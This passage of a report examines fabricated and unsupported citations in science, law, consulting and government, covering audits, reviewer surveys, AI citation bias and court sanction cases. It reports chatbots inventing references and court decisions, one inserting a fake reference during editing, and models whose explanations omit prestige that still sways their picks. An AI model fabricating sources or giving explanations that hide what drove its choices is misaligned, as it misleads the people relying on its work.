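According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, which leaves about 45 on which they had acted. Many of the rest were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, and anyone who looked up a handful of the 30 would almost certainly have noticed.

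### Checking conference papers by hand

The third audit, *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), used software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, most because they could not be traced and the rest because of seriously wrong details. About seven in ten flags were therefore false alarms, so an editor who deleted every reference such software flagged would remove mostly real ones.

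In 2025, 1.61% of papers had at least one invalid reference, compared with an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024. The increase is large, but the earlier rate was already more than half the 2025 level, and three of those five years fall almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. Some of the errors were copied. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title when citing a well-known method for making image classifiers more robust, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button on a conference website. Pasting that reference without checking it is much the same mistake as pasting an invented reference from a chatbot.

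The rise of 0.7 percentage points at these conferences is much smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv, where the share of papers with a few unmatched references rose by 3.6 points. Leading conferences select their papers, which may explain part of the difference. The hand check also gives some reason to suspect that the larger estimate includes references that exist but are hard to find.

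### Errors that somebody caught

All three audits count only the errors that reached the final text. They cannot show whether a reference came from an AI, whether anyone reviewed it, or how many other references a reviewer rejected before publication. According to *Practical Neurology*, the *Lancet* team could not determine what caused the fabrications and listed paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes.

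The same audit result can therefore fit very different catch rates. Suppose 0.27% of published references are fabricated, all by a model that invents a fifth of the references it suggests. If authors took 10% of their references from this model, 2% of all references would have been fabricated before anyone checked, and authors, peer reviewers and editors would together have caught about 86% of the fabrications. If authors took only 2% from the model, 0.4% would have been fabricated before checking, and about a third of those would have been caught. Nobody has measured how many references come from AI, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

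### What authors report

To find out whether people check, Xu, Qiu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, mostly in AI and computer security. They advertised on social media, emailed 300 authors and conference peer reviewers, and kept 94 responses. Three results have attracted the most attention. The last column shows the range within which the true figure could plausibly lie if the respondents were a random sample:

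| What respondents reported | Number | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text | 13 of 75 AI users | 17.3% | 10–27% |
| Had ever copied reference data from the internet unchecked | 39 of 94 | 41.5% | 32–52% |
| Did not check references carefully as a peer reviewer | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% |

The paper states that 17.3% "cite AI-suggested papers without reading them", but the question asked whether respondents had *ever* cited one without reading the *full text*. Of the 13 who had, eight had done it once or twice, and some may have read the abstract and the relevant results. Of the 39 who had copied reference data without checking it, 26 did so rarely. Of the 23 peer reviewers in the last row, 18 skimmed the reference list and only five ignored it.

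The 17.3% could also be too low for people who use AI for citations. Of the 75 AI users, 35 did not use AI for any task involving citations. If all 13 who had cited an AI suggestion without reading it in full were among the other 40, the rate in that group would be about a third. Fifteen respondents had used AI to find a citation where they needed one, the use closest to the tools described here, but the paper doesn't report their habits separately.

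A larger sample would narrow the ranges, but it wouldn't remove the bias from people choosing to take part and describing their own behaviour. Respondents may have wanted to appear diligent. Of the AI users, 65 of 75 said they always verified a reference from an AI tool even if it looked perfect, and 48 of 84 authors said they confirmed every time that a cited paper contained the claim. Yet 38 of the same 84 were willing to cite a paper from its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text. At least two authors, and probably more, gave both of these last two answers, which are hard to reconcile.

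### How peer reviewers treat citations

Peer reviewers see a citation after its author has approved it, so they could act as a second check. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examined how reviewers approach this check. The researchers interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 authors with peer-review experience who had published at a leading conference on human-computer interaction or on AI.

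The interviewees looked up sources that seemed central to a paper, such as those behind its method or its claim to be new, and tended to skip those for background and related work if the text sounded reasonable. Some considered accuracy the author's job. One opened references mainly hoping to learn something. Peer reviewers in the survey also reported checking fewer citations for background than for methods.

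This habit would let a citation of the 1980 opioid letter through. A paper on a new pain treatment might cite the letter in its introduction to support the claim that addiction is rare among patients who take opioids. The claim would be background that sounds plausible to many readers, and the paper's results would not depend on it.

Lack of time made checking difficult for 87.7% of respondents, and 63.1% had difficulty finding the exact statement in the source. About four in ten had trouble getting access to cited papers, and a similar share lacked knowledge of the field. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, peer reviewers most often wanted one that locates the supporting passage (72 people), while only 15 wanted one that checks whether the source exists. Supporting passages also did well in the experiments on what to show a reviewer.

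Conferences give peer reviewers little guidance on checking citations. Fang and colleagues read the peer reviewer instructions of six major conferences and found that only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations. None explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Peer reviewers who had noticed more guidance also reported checking more, but this may be because conscientious people both read instructions more closely and check more.

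Fewer than 5% of the people Fang and colleagues invited completed the survey. Those who answered 49 questions about citations probably care about them more than most, so checking may be rarer than respondents reported. The researchers also excluded anyone in China, which produces a large share of AI research, because their gift cards didn't work there.

### Citation errors before AI

Unsupported citations were a widespread problem before fabricated references became one. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers compared about 32,000 citations in medical papers with the sources. They estimate that 16.9% of citations were wrong and that 8.0% were seriously wrong, usually because the source did not support the claim at all. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so authors made almost all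 of these errors without chatbots.

The 16.9% includes small slips, such as writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients. It also includes citing a review article for a finding from another paper, where a reader may still be able to confirm the claim. The rate of strictly unsupported citations is therefore probably between 8.0% and 16.9%. Results varied so widely between studies that the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

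Accuracy did not improve over the four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher total error rate of 25.4%, but it counted errors differently. When the researchers applied their new method to the older studies, the rate was 17.0%.

Fang and colleagues mention an older estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited. They also note that Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 citations of the opioid letter in September 2026, nine years after the journal attached its warning.

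In the largest test of AI search tools, 30.6% of citing sentences misrepresented their source, nearly twice the human total of 16.9%. The comparison is rough, because the subjects and standards differed. It is also unfair to the AI tools, because the human figure describes published papers, which authors, peer reviewers and editors had a chance to correct, while the AI figure describes raw output.

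The comparison is fairer when a reviewer checks the tool's suggestions. Suppose 30% of the suggestions are wrong and the reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones. By the formula for residual error, the reviewer would have to catch 57% of the wrong ones to bring the error rate down to 16.9%, and 82% to bring it down to 8.0%. A reviewer who reads the sources could plausibly match ordinary human practice, and could do better with a tool that is wrong only 10% of the time.

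Before AI, 8.0% of medical citations were seriously wrong. Fabricated references make up 0.27% of references in biomedical papers, even at the higher estimate, so unsupported citations were about 30 times as common then as fabricated references are now. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that citing real papers for claims they don't make is a more common problem than fabrication, and harder to detect.

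### Good suggestions that tilt the whole list

Some harm is visible only in the reference list as a whole. A tool biased toward famous papers could suggest 20 real papers that each support the claim they are cited for. A reviewer would be right to accept each one, but the finished list would still neglect newer and less-known work, including work that disagrees.

Language models seem to prefer highly cited work when they suggest references from memory. Rao and colleagues describe two studies of this by Algaba and co-workers. In the first, three models filled in citations that the researchers had hidden in 166 machine-learning papers. The suggested works that existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers actually cited. In the second, GPT-4o generated about 274,000 references for 10,000 papers across many disciplines, and about 90% of those that existed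 were among the most-cited tenth of their field. Human authors also favour well-known work, but the first study found that the models favoured it much more strongly.

This preference for much-cited papers reinforces itself, because every accepted suggestion adds to the citation count of a paper that was already popular. It also doesn't protect against bad sources. For example, it would make a tool more likely to suggest the opioid letter.

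Tools that search might do better, since they choose from papers they have retrieved. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested only how models choose among papers. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a research question and ten computer science papers, and asked for the best one. Then they swapped the authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving every title and abstract unchanged. The models changed their recommendation in 2,328 of 5,940 comparisons (39%).

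Some of these changes may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day. But the changes favoured the papers with more prestigious details significantly more often than chance would explain. In a pilot with three small models, a paper's venue mattered more than its citation count, so the preference may be for prestige in general and not only for highly cited papers.

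Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to ignore prestige. After this instruction, the models mentioned prestige much less in their explanations, but their recommendations changed less. A reviewer who reads an explanation that discusses only a paper's content could therefore wrongly assume that prestige had not affected the recommendation.

AI models favour some papers over others even when signs of prestige are hidden. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, using invented authors, altered dates and no citation counts. Eleven models from three companies wrote short reviews, each citing at most 10 of 30 papers drawn at random. The 12 papers cited most often in these reviews received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with about 16% if the models had chosen at random. The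 models largely agreed on the favourites, which shows a shared preference for certain titles and abstracts, separate from a tendency to cite work that is already much cited.

Eight human experts given the same task spread their citations about as evenly as random choice would. But one person did most of the work, and an even spread doesn't prove that the experts picked better papers. The agreement among models matters more for reviewers. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration, so someone who asks a second company's model for alternatives may not get an independent opinion.

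Evidence from published papers is mixed on whether AI use shifts citations toward prominent work. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with fabricated references also cited more prominent scholars in their real references. But *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which shares four authors with that audit, found that researchers who adopted language models cited more books, newer papers and less-cited work. These findings can both be true because the two groups differ. Researchers who published fabricated references probably took them from a model's memory without checking, while the wider group of adopters includes people who used AI to search or only to polish their prose. The effect on the literature may therefore depend on how people use the tools.

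A reviewer can notice a tilt toward highly cited papers only by looking at the accepted sources together. One simple test is to count how many are among the most-cited tenth of their field, and to compare that with the count for a list somebody compiled without the tool. The comparison matters because highly cited papers are often the right ones to cite, so a high count alone doesn't show that the tool has left anything out.

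## Cases from courts, consultancies and government

Audits count the errors in finished texts but rarely show whether anyone opened the source. Court records sometimes do, because judges ask lawyers what they checked. Some lawyers never checked the AI's references, while others checked and still missed a false one. Somebody eventually caught the error in every case below, so these cases can show how people miss errors but not how often.

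### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the reply under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023.

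LoDuca opened none of the cited decisions. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) found that LoDuca had read the document only for style and grammar, trusting a colleague of more than 25 years. He failed to check the citations, but this was hardly automation bias, because he was relying on a person.

Schwartz did check at least one case, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". He couldn't find the full decision but relied on it anyway, supposing that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." Castel notes that this search may have come before the first filing or a later one. Relying on the case after the search failed was automation bias in its strong form. A reviewer learns little from a failed search unless they know that the tool can invent things.

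Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. They couldn't locate most of the decisions, and told the court that the few they found did not support Mata's points. In the online database *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law for this case.

LoDuca and Schwartz missed several chances to notice the problem. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's response to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he filed excerpts that Schwartz had collected and that, according to Charlotin, also came from ChatGPT. The "Varghese" excerpt began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and its citation led to another case.

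Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He punished them largely for what they did after the warning, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

### Corrections that leave errors in place

In several later cases, a warning did not make the next check more thorough. eDiscovery Today's *Automation Bias is Happening. How Do We Stop It?* describes a brief from lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, that contained many invented citations. Michael Wilner, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, questioned two of them. The lawyers then filed a "corrected" version that contained at least six other AI errors. Wilner struck out every version, refused the evidence the lawyers had asked for, and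 ordered the firms to pay $31,100 of the other side's legal fees.

The lawyers seem to have treated Wilner's two questions as a complete list of the errors. His questions were closer to a spot check, so they should have checked every other reference too. Other lawyers have made the same mistake. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained fake cases.

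A correction can make an error harder to find. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to having revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations. The lawyer then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A reader can expose a false quotation by searching the decision for the words, but has to understand the decision to see that a description of it is inaccurate.

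In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. The resulting penalty of $110,204 was the largest against American lawyers in Charlotin's database as of October 2026.

### A reference inserted during editing

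Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, missed one in his own work. He told a Chinese newspaper reporter, Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?") that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Unlike the lawyer in *Leiske*, who did not check what the AI had changed, Topaz checked every citation, because he studies AI and knew that it invents references. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned a citation that turned out to be a fabricated reference added by the chatbot.

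Topaz's account doesn't make the order of events clear. He may have overlooked the reference, despite being an unusually well-informed reviewer, or the chatbot may have added it after he had checked that part of the text. An author can easily guard against the second possibility by comparing the reference list before and after each AI edit, by eye or with a simple program, and looking up anything new or altered.

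Topaz wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review. He thinks the technology is ready and blames the delay on cost and established routines. Such a check would probably have caught his fabricated reference.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, published a report on how companies and public bodies around the world were using "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references in June 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* classes five as accurate and 28 as altered versions of references to real sources, usually with a paraphrased title. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

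GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Its verdicts, sorted by whether the reference itself was accurate, are as follows:

| Reference | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Someone who checked only titles and publishers would have passed all five accurate references, although only one of the sources fully supported its claim. They would also have rejected 11 references whose sources fully supported the claims. The numbers are small and GPTZero's grading is uneven (it gave one source "partial support" because the source was of poor quality), but they illustrate how little a reviewer can infer from a correct reference about whether the source supports the claim.

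Anyone who opened the sources would have noticed some of the mismatches. KPMG cited a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the "agents" in the article were people. The best match for a claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

GPTZero suspects that an AI tool produced the references and that nobody at KPMG checked them. GPTZero has a commercial interest in this claim, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) treats both the tool and the extent of AI use as unconfirmed. But evidence of errors in the text also comes from organisations that the report describes. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that four of them told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's account of them was wrong. Business Today (2026) reports that the bank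 UBS called its entry "factually incorrect".

KPMG removed the report and began a review. In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it expects staff to use human oversight "to validate content and verify independent sources". KPMG had a rule that covered this case, but it did not say in the statement whether anyone tried to follow it.

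The errors had been public for nearly eight months. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of the report's claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. A search tool could have suggested the report as a source for one of the false claims it contained. A reviewer who opened the report would have found the claim there, under a well-known firm's name.

### Government reports and prosecutors

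Governments both write and receive such documents. City AM reports that Deloitte, another of the four firms, partially refunded Australia's federal government in October 2025 because AI had introduced several errors into a report. The refund is unusual because the organisation that should have caught the errors paid some of the cost. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five incidents in which AI text or references embarrassed governments.

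A senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a non-existent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on an Irish blog, quotes a *Guardian* report that traces the reference to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the lawyer's explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". If the *Guardian* is right, she may not have set out to use AI. Requiring someone to open every cited decision would prevent this kind of error, but a ban on using chatbots for legal research might not.

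Brinsa describes an American government lawyer who gave a different explanation for false citations, telling the court that he had filed a draft by mistake. If so, he may have had the same problem as Topaz, because checking one version of a text does not ensure that another is correct.

### How many court cases there are

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A case normally qualifies if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and if the court discussed the AI use more than in passing. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database counts decisions rather than individual citations, and many of the decisions end in a warning. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate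 British list, had reached 100 cases by October, but that count includes suspected cases.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. In October 2026 Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The court record identified the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases.

These figures cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many court documents were written with AI, including those with no errors and those whose errors nobody noticed. If lawyers and litigants had filed a million such documents, 2,334 cases would be about one in 430, and if they had filed 20 million, about one in 8,600. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but nobody can confirm that from his database.

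The number of cases seems to be falling, but recent counts are incomplete because Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. He counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, and he largely credits better AI tools for the fall. The database contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from November's total leaves 944 from earlier years, so he has since added more than 200 that were missing. Similar additions for the summer of 2026 could remove much of the fall.

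### Tools that search real cases

Lawyers can buy research tools that retrieve decisions from a legal database before answering. These tools should rarely invent a case, but a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), put their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the range includes more than invented cases. The tools have probably improved since, but the range is close to the 10% to 30% suggested earlier as a starting guess for unsupported suggestions.

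AI tools made for lawyers have already led to trouble in court. In *Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company provides the tool. Of the 117 cases involving American lawyers in which the tool was named, roughly 30 to 40 involved a product made for lawyers. This count doesn't show how risky these products are compared with ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each.

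*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) summarises results from Harvey, a legal AI company, for a newer test of whole briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

Even a careful reader can miss the last of these errors, because a decision may exist and say exactly what the brief claims but no longer be good law. The decision itself would not show this, so the lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each case. Scientific papers pose a similar problem when they are later retracted or given a warning, such as the note that the *New England Journal of Medicine* attached to the 1980 opioid letter.

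Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free software checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Hicks points out that the software does not check whether a case supports the argument.

### What the person who signs must do

Courts have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of banning it. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that federal Rule 11 gives lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. A New York appeals court ruled that using AI does not reduce the duty to verify facts and citations, according to the NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, which Vaquill quotes, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. That is reasonable, but it leaves each lawyer to decide how much checking is enough.

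Some newer rules are more specific, such as one cited by the UNC Law Library that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as a duty to confirm names, numbers and quotations, but not whether each decision supports the argument.

An additional lawyer may sign a brief without checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which a judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but accepted responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Lack of time can prevent a check, because nobody can read a brief's cases in the last few minutes before a deadline. It is not the whole explanation, though, since LoDuca had plenty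 of time and still read only for style.

Some judges also expect the opposing lawyer to check citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's fictional citations. The court did not punish him but, according to the ABA Journal, said lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. An opponent is in some ways a better second reviewer than a colleague, because an opponent gains from finding an error. Reports like KPMG's have no such adversary, which may help explain why the errors in KPMG's took eight months to surface, while Avianca's lawyers found their opponents' errors in two weeks.

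### Whether sanctions reduce errors

No study has compared similar courts with and without strict penalties, so the only evidence is trends and individual cases. These show little sign that penalties are a strong deterrent. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October, despite the publicity for *Mata*. But many more lawyers were using AI by then, and judges had learned what to look for, so penalties may have prevented some errors even though the total rose.

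Warnings sometimes fail even when people have just received them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case and promised not to do it again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. The state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026.

The usual penalty is also modest. Of the 587 American lawyers' cases that Vaquill counted, 158 recorded a penalty of more than a dollar, and the median of those was $3,000. A lawyer who considered only the money and expected to be caught rarely might decide that reading every decision was not worth the time. But lawyers also risk embarrassment and professional discipline. Charlotin's database lists a professional sanction in 116 of the cases. In a 2026 case, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for six months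 and fined them $2,500 each.

Harsher punishment doesn't easily explain the recent fall in cases either. In Langham's (2026) American figures, which cover everyone in the database, including people without lawyers, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%). Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may have been unfinished, which would make that year's figures too low.

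Penalties give lawyers a reason to admit errors. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The judges in *Lnu* made a similar point, and told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court at once and disclose the error's source. This incentive helps get errors corrected, but it doesn't make lawyers read the cases before filing.

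Experiments suggest that more specific warnings could help a little. In one at Boston University, reported by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify its summaries, but not its answers to mathematical problems. Some students said they trusted its mathematics, and others said they had too little time to check.

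Sanctions may also change which errors people make. A lawyer who fears a fine can quickly confirm that every case exists. This removes the errors that opponents and judges find most easily, but leaves real cases that don't support the argument. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) recounts the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Better search tools would produce the same shift, so the change in errors does not show that lawyers have started to check.
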